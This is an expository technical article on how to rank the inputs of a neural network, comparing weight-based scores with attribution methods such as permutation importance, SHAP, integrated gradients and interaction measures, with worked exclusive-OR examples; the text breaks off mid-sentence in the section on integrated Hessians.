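For networks without activation functions, there is a proof. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, consider linear networks with L layers of weights. With two layers, the network computes W₂W₁x, its slopes are the same everywhere, and

AGOP = W₁ᵀW₂ᵀW₂W₁

Suppose the layers are balanced in the sense that W₂ᵀW₂ = W₁W₁ᵀ. Substituting this gives

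AGOP = W₁ᵀW₁W₁ᵀW₁ = (W₁ᵀW₁)²

so the ansatz holds exactly with s = ½. With L layers, repeating the substitution gives (W₁ᵀW₁)ᴸ, and the exponent is 1/L. Training in very small steps keeps the layers balanced if they start that way. If they don't, weight decay makes the imbalance die away exponentially, and the ansatz holds in the limit. In an experiment with five linear layers followed by a ReLU layer, Tansley and colleagues compared the two matrices for the linear part. The cosine similarity rose from 0.915 before training to 1.000 after it. Deeper networks took longer to get there.

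A linear network with a single output computes y = Σᵢ aᵢxᵢ, and every power of its AGOP ranks the inputs by |aᵢ|. The weights of a balanced network then give the same ranking as the regression coefficients would, though the analogy between weights and coefficients is exact only in this setting.

With several outputs, ranking inputs by weight size can fail even though the ansatz holds. In a balanced two-layer linear network with outputs x₁ + x₂ and 0.8·x₃, the squared slopes summed over the outputs are 1, 1 and 0.64. The sums of squared incoming weights are the diagonal of the AGOP's square root, which is 0.71, 0.71 and 0.8, so x₃ moves from last place to first. This happens because x₁ and x₂ share a hidden unit and its outgoing weight, so each needs a smaller incoming weight than it would alone.

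For nonlinear networks, Tansley and colleagues give a counterexample:

y = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂)

with data spread evenly over positive and negative values of both inputs. The incoming weights are 1 from x₁ to the first unit and 1 from x₂ to the second, so WᵀW has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. The slope in x₁ is 1 when x₁ is above 0 and 0 otherwise, and likewise for x₂. (The preprint has "above 1" here, a misprint.) Each slope is 1 half the time, and both are 1 a quarter of the time, so the AGOP has ½ on the diagonal and ¼ elsewhere. No positive power of this matrix has zeros off the diagonal, and the ansatz fails for every s.

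However, the example is a weak objection to ranking inputs by their weights. Both matrices correctly give x₁ and x₂ the same rank, and for s = ½ the cosine similarity between the matrices is still 0.97. The matrices differ in their entries for pairs of inputs, which a ranking doesn't use.

In a more troubling example, Tansley and colleagues then add a third unit with incoming weights of 1 from both inputs and an outgoing weight of 0. The unit has no effect on the output, but WᵀW now has 2s on the diagonal and 1s elsewhere, and the ansatz holds exactly with s = 1. So the ansatz can hold for one network and fail for another that computes the same function. An idle unit with an incoming weight of 3 from x₁ alone would break the tie between the inputs without changing the output. Weight decay would shrink the incoming weights of either idle unit to zero, which again shows how much the case for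 weights depends on weight decay.

Whether weight size is informative also depends on the optimiser. Kumar (2026), in *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?*, studies an idealised version of Muon, a training method that takes equally large steps in every direction where the gradient is not zero. The weights therefore keep moving by a fixed amount even when little remains to be learned. With the outgoing weights frozen, the AGOP could line up with the directions that the target function depends on without the weights concentrating there. Kumar points out that this doesn't refute the ansatz, which compares the weights with the network's own AGOP. But it is a reason to be cautious about inferring relevance from weight size in a network trained this way. Nyström similarly concludes that alignment between weights and slopes varies from layer to layer and is not a universal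 consequence of training.

### What weight size equals when training has converged

The ansatz is a guess that often comes close. Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, replace it with an equation that must hold. Let the training loss be the average of a loss ℓ over n examples plus λ/2 times the sum of squared weights, and let z = Wx be the totals of the first hidden layer, leaving out biases. When training has converged, the derivative of the training loss in W is zero:

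λW + (1/n)·Σ (∂ℓ/∂z)·xᵀ = 0

Multiplying from the left by Wᵀ gives

λWᵀW + (1/n)·Σ Wᵀ(∂ℓ/∂z)·xᵀ = 0

By the chain rule, Wᵀ(∂ℓ/∂z) is the slope of the loss in the inputs, ∂ℓ/∂x, so

WᵀW = −(1/(nλ))·Σ (∂ℓ/∂x)·xᵀ

The sums run over the training examples. The theorem requires weight decay because it divides by λ, but it assumes nothing about the activation function or the number of layers.

For an individual input and squared error, the diagonal of the equation becomes

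Σⱼ wᵢⱼ² = (2/λ) · average of (y − f)·(∂f/∂xᵢ)·xᵢ

where f is the network's output and y the correct one. The right-hand side measures how much the fit would still improve if the network amplified xᵢ a little. At convergence, this remaining benefit exactly offsets the penalty on the weights of xᵢ.

A network with one input can serve as a check. Let a single ReLU unit without a bias learn y = 0.5·x₃, where x₃ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and set λ = 0.01. The penalty makes the network fall slightly short of the target, at f = 0.49·x₃, with both weights equal to 0.7. The error is 0.01 when x₃ = 1, which happens half the time, so the right-hand side is 200 · ½ · 0.01 · 0.49 · 1 = 0.49, which matches the squared weight, 0.7².

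In the formula, weight size depends on the slope in xᵢ, the value of xᵢ, and the remaining error in the same cases. An input's weights can be large because its slope is large in the cases that are hardest to fit, even if those cases are rare. Moving the zero point of an input's scale can also change the result.

In the MNIST networks, the correlation between WᵀW and the theorem's matrix was 0.999 with all 60,000 training pictures, compared with 0.909 for the square root of the AGOP. With 1,000 pictures it was 0.890, below the AGOP's 0.899, which is possible because the networks had not converged exactly. When Boix-Adsera and colleagues followed networks through training on CIFAR-10, the theorem's matrix had little correlation with WᵀW until a sharp rise near the end, so someone who stops training early can't rely on the equation.

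### Finding the inputs of a parity

Parity is a natural test of whether weight size can identify inputs that interact, because none of its inputs has a main effect. Boix-Adsera and colleagues generated examples with 50 inputs, each positive or negative with the same absolute value. The label depended only on whether the product of k of the inputs was positive. For k = 2, this is exclusive-OR with its outputs swapped. The task was to find those k inputs.

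The learner was a recursive feature machine, an algorithm that Radhakrishnan and colleagues designed to imitate the ansatz without a neural network. It works in rounds:

1. Fit a kernel machine, which predicts the label of a new case from its similarity to the training examples. In the first round, all inputs count equally towards similarity.
2. Calculate the AGOP of the fitted predictor, or the theorem's matrix in the newer variant.
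3. Use the matrix to stretch the inputs, so that those with steeper slopes count for more, and start again.

A small advantage for the relevant inputs in the first round can grow in later rounds. With 500 examples for k = 2, 5,000 for k = 3 and 50,000 for k = 4, both variants picked out the right inputs within five rounds. The number of possible input sets grows from 1,225 pairs to 19,600 triples and 230,300 sets of four. On parity, the newer variant became unstable if the rounds continued after it converged, so it needed early stopping.

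This is good evidence that squared slopes can locate the inputs of an interaction, but weaker evidence about the weights of neural networks, because the algorithm sets its weights from the slopes (or from the theorem's matrix) instead of learning them by gradient descent. Boix-Adsera and colleagues compared the kernel machine with a one-hidden-layer ReLU network, using k = 4 and 25,000 examples. Both went through a similar abrupt transition in learning, but this does not show that they put their weights on the same inputs.

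If a network trained with weight decay has converged and computes the parity of four inputs while ignoring the other 46, the earlier argument implies that only the four have nonzero weights. Tansley and colleagues observed something similar on an easier problem. They trained ReLU networks with weight decay on a function of 20 inputs that varied in only five directions (weighted sums of the inputs), and the first-layer weights became concentrated in about five directions. The match was closer with 8,192 examples than with 2,048. Using weights to separate relevant inputs from irrelevant ones is more modest than using them to rank inputs, and it has better support.

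### When weights and slopes give opposite rankings

Boix-Adsera and colleagues also constructed a case in which the ansatz fails badly, and the inputs in it interact. The function is

y = τ·x₁x₂ + x₃x₄

with τ = 0.02. Nearly all the data sit at the single point (1, 1, 0, 0). With probability p = 0.00001, each input is instead 0, 1 or 2 at random.

The slopes in x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄ are τx₂, τx₁, x₄ and x₃. At (1, 1, 0, 0) they equal 0.02, 0.02, 0 and 0. The slopes in x₃ and x₄ can be as large as 2, but only in the rare random cases, so x₁ and x₂ have the larger mean squared slopes.

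The network has hidden units that square their totals, and it can build a product from two of them:

x₃x₄ = ¼(x₃ + x₄)² − ¼(x₃ − x₄)²

The product x₁x₂ works the same way, but its outgoing weights are smaller by the factor τ. Weight decay spreads this factor over the incoming and outgoing weights. For squaring units, the arrangement with the smallest weight penalty has squared incoming weights for x₁ and x₂ that are smaller than those for x₃ and x₄ by the factor τ^(2/3), or about 0.07. Ranking the inputs by weight size therefore puts x₃ and x₄ first.

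Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained a network with 10 hidden units for a million steps. The AGOP's cosine similarity to WᵀW was below 0.068, while that of the theorem's matrix was 0.994. They also proved that the ansatz can fail for any choice of the power s, because some values of τ, p and λ bring the similarity arbitrarily close to zero.

It would be natural to conclude that the weights are misleading here. Calculating the other kinds of importance for the exact function suggests otherwise:

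| | x₁ and x₂ | x₃ and x₄ |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared incoming weights (smallest penalty) | 0.058 | 0.79 |
| Mean squared slope | 0.0004 | 0.000017 |
| Largest change in output from changing the input alone | 0.08 | 4 |
| Increase in mean squared error without the input | 0.0000000044 | 0.000011 |

The weights give the same ranking as the last two rows. Losing x₁ adds almost no error, because x₁ is nearly always 1 and one can assume that it is. Losing x₃ adds 2,500 times as much, because x₃ matters in exactly the rare cases where the output varies a great deal. The mean squared slope instead measures how much the output would move if we changed an input slightly in a typical case. By that measure x₁ or x₂ matters most, because changing x₃ does nothing while x₄ is 0.

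Suppose x₃ and x₄ are the doses of two drugs that few patients take but that are dangerous in combination. A doctor who wants to know what drives the predicted risk for a patient who takes neither should look at the slopes. Someone deciding which questions to keep on the intake form should look at the loss of accuracy from dropping each one, and would be wrong to drop the questions about the two drugs.

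The weights ranked the inputs correctly by their effect on accuracy partly by luck. Suppose x₁ and x₂ vary over 0, 1 and 2 in every case, while x₃ and x₄ are still nonzero only with probability p. The function and the smallest weights that compute it are unchanged, so the weights still rank x₃ and x₄ first, but losing x₁ now reduces accuracy 40 times as much as losing x₃. The weights of a network that has learned the function exactly don't show how often each input varies. Multiplying the length of each input's weights by the input's standard deviation restores some of that information, and in this example it gives the correct order for both versions of the data.

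## Ranking inputs by what the network does

The alternative to scoring the weights is to run the network and record how its output responds to each input. This takes into account how often an input varies and which hidden units are active when it does, information that the weights don't contain. It also avoids most of the problems caused by changes to the weights that leave the network's function the same.

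Implementation invariance, the requirement behind the earlier tests with sign flips and rescaling, comes from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. A method that uses only the network's outputs always meets it. Slopes meet it too wherever they exist, because the slope of the output belongs to the function and not to the weights. Some methods run the network and still fail. DeepLIFT, for example, explains the output for one case by comparing it with a reference case. At every unit, it divides the change in the unit's output by the change in its total, and uses this ratio in place of a slope. Sundararajan and colleagues test it on two networks:

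f = ReLU( ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂) )

g = ReLU( ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂) )

If x₁ is at least 1, the totals inside the outer ReLUs are equal. If x₁ is below 1, neither total is positive, so both outputs are 0. The two networks therefore compute the same function. Both output 1 at x₁ = 3, x₂ = 1 and 0 at the reference (0, 0). In f, the final unit's total rises from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, a ratio of ½, so x₁ gets 3 · ½ = 1.5 and x₂ gets −1 · ½ = −0.5. In g, the total rises from 0 to 1, the ratio is 1, and x₁ gets 2 and x₂ gets −1. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), another method that passes credit backwards through the layers, fails on the same pair of networks.

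*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists plain slopes, integrated gradients and exact Shapley values as meeting the requirement unconditionally, and DeepLIFT and LRP as meeting it only under certain conditions. The connection-weight score's zeros in network B showed that meeting the requirement is not enough.

### Dividing up the variance

Several measures start from the variance of the output, which is 5/16 in the running example, y = (x₁ XOR x₂) + 0.5·x₃. Measuring each input from its midpoint, with zᵢ = xᵢ − ½, separates the sources of this variance:

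y = ¾ − 2z₁z₂ + ½z₃

The product term is always ½ or −½ and the last term ¼ or −¼, which gives the familiar variances of 1/4 and 1/16.

An input's main-effect share is the variance of its main effect divided by the variance of the output. No term contains z₁ or z₂ alone, so x₁ and x₂ each have a share of 0, and x₃ has a share of (1/16)/(5/16) = 0.2. The remaining 0.8 of the variance comes from interactions between inputs.

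An input's total effect is the share of the variance that involves it, alone or through interactions. With independent inputs, we can calculate it by holding all the other inputs fixed and taking the variance that is left. Whatever x₂ and x₃ are, y has two equally likely values that lie 1 apart, so the variance left for x₁ is 1/4 and its total effect is (1/4)/(5/16) = 0.8. The same is true of x₂. For x₃, the two values lie 0.5 apart, so the variance left is 1/16 and the total effect is 0.2. The total effects add up to 1.8 because the interaction between x₁ and x₂ counts toward both. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (Cho and Joseph, 2026) shows that, in general, an interaction between k inputs counts k times.

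The variances left, 1/4 and 1/16, are also the squared errors of the best predictions without x₁ and without x₃. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) prove in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* that the total effect (before dividing by the variance) equals the rise in squared error when one retrains the best possible model without the input, or when one keeps the model and averages its output over the missing input, given the others. With unlimited data and a perfect model, retraining and averaging therefore give the same number, though textbooks often treat them as methods that cannot be compared.

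Making the shares add up to 1 requires a rule for splitting the interaction between x₁ and x₂. The usual choice is the rule Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The inputs enter one at a time, in every possible order, and each gets the average increase in explained variance when it enters. x₁ adds 1/4 if it enters after x₂, which happens in half of the orders, and nothing otherwise, so it gets 1/8, or 0.4 of the total variance. By symmetry x₂ also gets 0.4, and x₃, which adds 1/16 in any order, gets 0.2.

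### Shuffling an input

Leo Breiman's permutation importance (2001) measures how much the network's error rises after shuffling one input's values among the cases and leaving everything else unchanged. It requires no variance formula. Shuffling changes the value of x₁ half the time, and the output is then wrong by 1, so the mean squared error rises by ½ · 1² = 0.5. It also rises by 0.5 for x₂, and by ½ · 0.5² = 0.125 for x₃.

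Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, prove that these numbers are twice the variance left if the network predicts perfectly, the error is squared and the inputs are independent. The doubling doesn't affect the ranking. It occurs because the shuffled value varies as much as the original, and the error includes both variations.

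### Shapley values for single predictions

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, applies Shapley's rule to one prediction at a time. It takes the difference between the network's output for a case and its average output, and divides that difference among the inputs. When an input is absent, SHAP averages the output over that input's distribution.

In the case (1, 0, 1), y = 1.5. With no inputs known, the average output is 0.75. Learning x₁ = 1 first leaves the average at 0.75, because x₂ is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. Learning x₁ = 1 when x₂ = 0 is already known raises it by 0.5. x₁ gets the average of these two changes, 0.25, and so does x₂. Learning x₃ = 1 raises the average by 0.25 in any order. The three values add up to 0.75, the difference between y and the average output. In the other seven cases only the signs change.

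*How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) describes how scientists rank inputs by their average absolute SHAP values over many cases, then discard the inputs with the smallest averages. In the running example, the average is 0.25 for every input.

| Measure | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main-effect share | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
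| Total effect | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Variance divided by Shapley's rule | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Rise in squared error after shuffling | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Mean absolute Shapley value | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

All five measures meet implementation invariance, but they disagree on whether x₁ ranks below x₃, above it or level with it. The tie, which SHAP produces, is the least obvious result. The interaction term has size ½, twice the size of x₃'s term. The total effect squares the sizes and credits x₁ and x₂ with the whole interaction each, so each scores four times as high as x₃. Dividing the variance among the inputs by Shapley's rule halves the interaction after the squaring, so x₁ and x₂ each score twice as high as x₃. SHAP halves the term itself, to ¼, which is the size of x₃'s term. Squaring the Shapley values before averaging them would not break the tie, since the squares are 1/16 for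 all three inputs.

When more than two inputs interact, the tie becomes a reversal. If the parity of k inputs replaces the exclusive-OR, the interaction term still has size ½, and each parity input has a mean absolute Shapley value of 1/(2k). For k = 3 this is 0.17, below x₃'s 0.25, although flipping a parity input still changes the output twice as much as flipping x₃. The variance shares still rank the parity inputs above x₃ at k = 3, but they tie at k = 4 and reverse from k = 5. The ratio of total effects stays at four to one for every k. Whether this counts against Shapley's rule depends on how the scores are used. If they must add up to the output, then ten inputs that produce one effect together must share the credit for it. But someone who uses the scores to discard the lowest-ranked inputs may discard the parity inputs first.

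A related objection is that a Shapley value mixes an input's main effect with its interactions. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) explains that when the inputs are independent, each input's value is its own main effect plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in. The score of 0.25 comes entirely from interaction for x₁ and entirely from the main effect for x₃, but a reader can't tell this from the score alone. *InstaSHAP* (2025) adds that when inputs are correlated, Shapley values also mix interaction with redundancy, the information that inputs share.

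The usual reply is to look at more than the average. When x₃ = 1, its Shapley value is always +0.25. When x₁ = 1, its Shapley value is +0.25 if x₂ = 0 and −0.25 if x₂ = 1. A plot of Shapley values against the input's own value therefore shows one cluster for x₃ = 1 and two for x₁ = 1. Another option is to report each input's main-effect share next to its total effect. These are 0 and 0.8 for x₁, and both are 0.2 for x₃. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) proposes a third option, which is to split each Shapley value into a main effect and scores for pairs of inputs.

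Computing an exact Shapley value requires the network's output for every subset of inputs. The number of subsets grows from 8 for three inputs to over a billion for thirty, so in practice software estimates the values from a sample of subsets.

### Slopes

Calculating a network's slopes takes little compute, since one backward pass gives the slopes in all inputs at once. In network B, the slopes in x₁ average 0 over the unit square and their squares average 1. The same holds for network A, although its slopes change sign along x₁ + x₂ = 1 instead of x₁ = x₂. For 0.5·x₃, the average slope is 0.5 and the mean square is 0.25. Ranking by signed average therefore puts x₃ first, while ranking by mean square (the diagonal entries of the AGOP) puts it last.

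The same cancellation can also occur in curves that show the average prediction for each value of an input, as *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025) points out. The curve for x₁ is flat. The paper's remedy is to measure the variation along a separate curve for each case and then average those measurements.

*Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) notes that mean squared slopes provide upper bounds on total effects, given suitable assumptions about smoothness and the distribution of the inputs. If the inputs of the running example are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the bound on the variance left is the mean squared slope divided by π², which is 0.10 for x₁ and 0.025 for x₃. The actual values are 0.05 and 0.021, so the bounds rank the two inputs correctly but put the ratio between them at four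 to one instead of 2.4 to one. Slopes can be more misleading when a function has fine ripples. For example, the term 0.01·sin(1000x) has slopes of up to 10 but never moves the output by more than 0.02.

Real cases in the running example are corners of the square, where the slopes are often undefined because a ReLU unit has a kink where its total is exactly 0. In network A, one of the two units is at its kink at (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), and in network B both units are at (0, 0) and (1, 1). The common software libraries set the slope of ReLU at 0 to 0 by convention. At (0, 1), the software therefore treats A's second unit as off and returns a slope of +1 for x₁, even though raising x₁ lowers A's output at a rate of 1. Averaged over the data, the squared slope that the software returns for x₁ is 0.75 in A and 0.5 in B, although both networks have the same outputs on the data. For x₃ it is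 0.125 in both.

The convention can even break implementation invariance. Stock and Gribonval's identity provides an example:

ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x − 1) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x) − 1

At x = 0 the software returns a slope of 0 for the left-hand side and −1 for the right-hand side. This is why *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025) claims invariance for its gradient-based method only when both networks are differentiable at the points where the method evaluates them. Cases rarely fall exactly on a kink when inputs are measured on a continuous scale, but yes-or-no inputs are worth checking for this problem.

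### Integrated gradients

Slopes have another weakness, which Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate with f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 from there on. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so a slope-based score misses an input that has taken the output from 0 to 1. Their method, integrated gradients, adds up the slopes along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the case x:

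IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ( x′ + α(x − x′) ) dα

In the example, with baseline 0, the slope is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so the score is 2 · ½ = 1. The scores of all inputs always add up to f(x) − f(x′). In practice, one approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points and checks that the scores add up to approximately this difference.

Janizek and colleagues used this method in their exclusive-OR example. In network A, with baseline (0, 0) and the case (1, 1), the slope in each input is +1 on the first half of the diagonal and −1 on the second, so both inputs get 0. Shapley's rule with the same baseline also gives both inputs 0, because changing either one first adds 1 and changing it second subtracts 1. The zeros are correct for this comparison, but they don't show whether the network uses x₁ and x₂, and another comparison gives different scores.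 SHAP, which averages over absent inputs, gives both inputs −0.25 at (1, 1), because the scores now split the difference between the output of 0 and the average output of ½.

In network B, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) lies entirely on the kink. The software's slopes cancel, and the scores are again 0 and 0. Network C has the same output as B throughout the square, but the same software gives x₁ a score of +1 and x₂ a score of −1. The scores add up to 0 in both networks, so checking the total doesn't reveal the discrepancy. Sensitivity to the baseline is a bigger problem than the software's convention. If we move the baseline from (0, 0) to (0, 0.01), the line touches the kink only at (1, 1), and the scores in B become −1 and +0.99. In A, the same move changes the score of x₁ from 0 to −0.005.

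Integrated gradients and Shapley's rule can disagree even when neither has a technical problem. Sundararajan and colleagues compare them on min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), with baseline (0, 0). On the straight line from the baseline to (1, 3), x₁ is always the smaller input, so integrated gradients assign it the whole change of 1. Shapley's rule assigns each input ½, because neither raises the minimum until the other has increased. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

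Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, object to choosing methods by such requirements at all. They prove that if a method's scores add up to the change in output, are zero for unused inputs, and add when functions are added, then for smooth functions each score equals slope times change in input, plus a remainder that depends on the function's curvature. The requirements therefore leave little choice of scores for nearly linear networks but a great deal for exclusive-OR, whose smooth formula x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ has slopes of 0 at the centre of the square. If we expand around that point, the remainder is the entire score.

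### The same network on different data

Every score that averages over cases depends on the data as well as the network. For example, a network might compute only exclusive-OR, on data where x₁ is 1 in half of the cases and x₂, which might record a rare gene variant, is 1 in only 10%. The output is still 1 half the time, so its variance is 1/4. When x₂ is known, x₁ determines the output, so the remaining variance is 1/4 and the total effect of x₁ is 1.0. When x₁ is known, the output varies only as much as x₂ does, so the remaining variance is 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.09 and the total effect of x₂ is 0.09/0.25 = 0.36.

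The function still treats the two inputs identically, and flipping either one always changes the output by 1. But someone with no record of x₂ can assume it is 0 and be right nine times out of ten. For prediction in this population, x₂ is therefore less important. In a population where half of the people carry the variant, the two inputs are equally important again.

The skewed data also give x₁ a main effect. Raising x₁ now raises the output in 90% of cases and lowers it in 10%, for an average change of +0.8. The main-effect share of x₁ is 0.64. If 90% of people carried the variant, the average change would be −0.8. So even the direction of an average effect can come from the data instead of the network.

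### When inputs are correlated

Shuffling an input breaks its connection with the others. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, object that the network must then make predictions for cases far from any in its training data. Borgonovo and colleagues give as examples children who are retired and people who finished high school before they were born. The importance score includes the network's outputs for such cases, even though the training data don't determine them.

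Shuffling can change a ranking even if every combination of inputs occurs. In the running example, suppose x₁ and x₂ agree in 95% of cases, and each is still 1 half the time. Shuffling x₁ changes its value in half of the cases, so the squared error rises by 0.5 as before, compared with 0.125 for x₃. If x₁ is instead redrawn based on x₂, so that the two still agree 95% of the time, its value changes in only 2 · 0.05 · 0.95 = 9.5% of cases, and the error rises by 0.095. This restricted shuffling therefore ranks x₃ first instead of x₁.

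Both rankings are correct. The network responds more strongly to x₁, but x₂ nearly always reveals x₁'s value, so a model without x₁ would have a squared error of only 0.0475, while one without x₃ would have 0.0625. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that restricted shuffling gives twice these losses for a perfect predictor. For continuous inputs, they propose converting each input to a bell-shaped scale, predicting it from the others, shuffling only the prediction errors, and converting back. The result has the right distribution if the converted inputs follow a multivariate normal distribution. With a few yes-or-no inputs, one can instead shuffle x₁ among cases that agree on every other input.

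Reyero Lobo and colleagues defend unrestricted shuffling as a way to tell whether an input matters, but not as a way to rank the inputs that do. A perfect predictor ignores any input that adds nothing to the others, so shuffling that input leaves the predictor's error unchanged. A score of zero therefore identifies inputs that can be left out. They support this with results from a range of trained models, including neural networks. They concede that extrapolation can distort the estimates and that they know of no fully valid significance test for shuffling scores.

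When inputs are correlated, Shapley values depend on how one averages over absent inputs. Averaging over their distribution given the known inputs keeps every case realistic, but it gives credit to an input that the function doesn't use if that input is correlated with one it does use. Cho and Joseph calculate that if y = x₁ and x₂ has correlation ρ with x₁ (both normally distributed), the variance share of x₂ is ρ²/2, or about 40% at ρ = 0.9. Most SHAP software instead averages over the absent inputs regardless of the known ones. This gives unused inputs exactly zero, but the calculation again includes unrealistic cases.

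Unrealistic cases can also hide an input's effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues construct a function of two inputs whose data lie on a ring. The function depends on x₁ on the ring, but the Shapley value of x₁ is 0 at every point there because the function's values off the ring are chosen to cancel the effect. To guarantee that no use of an input escapes notice, Bhattacharjee and colleagues shuffle each column of the data separately before calculating Shapley values. This enlarges the range of input combinations, and they prove that an input whose Shapley values are all zero over the enlarged range has no effect anywhere in it. Borgonovo and colleagues instead recommend using fewer unrealistic cases, because they want a guarantee that the score reflects data that can occur.

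Proportional marginal effects, a compromise that Herin and colleagues proposed in 2024, keep the shares adding up to 1 without giving unused inputs a share. This proportional rule also uses every order of the inputs but weights the orders unequally. Cho and Joseph compare it with Shapley's rule on y = x₁ + x₂ + 0.001·x₃, where x₃ has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. Shapley's rule gives x₃ 20% of the variance, and the proportional rule gives it 0.00005%. Cho and Joseph also extend the proportional rule to noisy data by first selecting the inputs that matter. In the running example with independent inputs, the proportional rule gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the same as Shapley's.

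Integrated gradients ignore dependence between inputs. In *Causal Integrated Gradients*, Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026) consider this a fault when the method is used in genetics. If one gene controls another and the network reads only the second, the first gets no credit. Their version passes credit upstream along a causal diagram that the user supplies. It can give a high score to an input that the network never uses, so it suits questions about the cell but not questions about the network.

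### Choosing a measure

Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that such disagreement tells us about the model only if the methods share the same baseline and the same treatment of absent inputs. The choice therefore has to start from the question:

| Question | Measure |
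|---|---|
| How much accuracy do I lose without this input? | Total effect, restricted shuffling, or retraining without the input |
| Does the network respond to this input at all? | Unrestricted shuffling, or Shapley values on separately shuffled columns |
| Does the input have an effect that survives averaging over the others? | Main-effect share |
| How can I divide the variance so that the shares add up to 1? | Shapley's rule, or the proportional rule if inputs are correlated |
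| Why did this case get this output and not the baseline's? | Shapley values or integrated gradients, with the baseline stated |
| How strongly does the output react to small changes? | Mean squared slope, away from kinks |

Total effects are the natural choice for selecting inputs, but each one describes only the removal of a single input while the rest stay. Cho and Joseph point out that when two inputs are always equal, both total effects are 0, yet only one of them can be dropped. Exclusive-OR has the reverse problem. In the running example, x₁ and x₂ each have a total effect of 0.8, but once x₁ is gone, x₂ predicts nothing and its total effect falls to 0. Anyone removing inputs one by one therefore has to recalculate the ranking after each removal.

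## Measuring the interaction itself

In the running example, y = (x₁ XOR x₂) + 0.5·x₃, a list of total effects gives 0.8 to x₁, 0.8 to x₂ and 0.2 to x₃. It doesn't show that x₁ matters only together with x₂. With more inputs, no list of single-input scores can show which inputs belong together. Compare

f = (x₁ XOR x₂) + (x₃ XOR x₄)

g = (x₁ XOR x₃) + (x₂ XOR x₄)

where the inputs are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In both functions, every input has a main-effect share of 0 and a total effect of 0.5. Any other measure that treats the inputs alike also gives all four the same score in f and in g. But someone who loses x₁ can stop collecting x₂ if the function is f, and x₃ if it is g.

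The remedy is to score groups of inputs as well. The variance of the running example splits naturally into such scores, because each term of y = ¾ − 2z₁z₂ + ½z₃ has its own variance:

| Source | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| x₃ alone | 0.2 |
| x₁ and x₂ together | 0.8 |
| Every other input, pair or triple | 0 |

These shares add up to 1 without a rule for dividing the interaction between x₁ and x₂, because the interaction has its own row. *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework* (Hu, Nair and colleagues, 2023) describes models that consist only of such terms, one for each important input and one for each important pair. The paper ranks the terms by standard deviation, which here would be ½ for the pair and ¼ for x₃, and plots each pair's term over the values of its two inputs. The plot is worth including in a report because the reader can't tell from a share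 of 0.8 whether the pair acts like an exclusive-OR or some other interaction.

### The four-point contrast

Raising x₁ changes the exclusive-OR by −1 if x₂ = 1 and by +1 if x₂ = 0. The four-point contrast is the difference between these effects:

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0) = 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2

which is also the coefficient of x₁x₂ in the formula x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. It says that raising both inputs from 0 changes the output by 2 less than the sum of the two separate changes. For x₁ and x₃ the contrast is 0, because their effects simply add. While x₁ alone has no fixed direction of effect, the pair has a definite score of −2.

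*Learning nonlinear interactions and cross-feature couplings with product-unit residual networks* (2026) scores a pair over a whole dataset by comparing each case with a reference case and averaging the absolute contrast. If we draw both cases at random from the running example, they differ in both x₁ and x₂ a quarter of the time. The contrast is then −2 if the two inputs change in the same direction and +2 if they change in opposite directions, so the pair scores 0.5. The other two pairs score 0.

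Taking the absolute value matters even more when three inputs interact. If the output is the parity of x₁, x₂ and x₃, the contrast for x₁ and x₂ is −2 when x₃ = 0 and +2 when x₃ = 1, so its average is 0. The effect of x₁ alone cancelled in the same way in the exclusive-OR. The contrast for all three inputs is the difference between −2 and +2, which is 4. In general, the contrast for k inputs adds and subtracts 2ᵏ outputs.

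Shapley's rule extends to pairs in the same way. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) contrasts the outputs for the four ways of including or leaving out the two inputs, then averages this contrast over the sets of other inputs that may be present. If we average the output over absent inputs, x₁ and x₂ score −0.5 at (1, 1), which is the value of −2z₁z₂ there.

### Integrated Hessians

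Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee's exclusive-OR example showed that integrated gradients give both inputs the same scores at (1, 1) as at the baseline (0, 0). Their solution is to apply the method twice. The first application gives input i a score φᵢ, which is itself a function of all the inputs. The second measures how much input j contributes to φᵢ. For two different inputs, the result is

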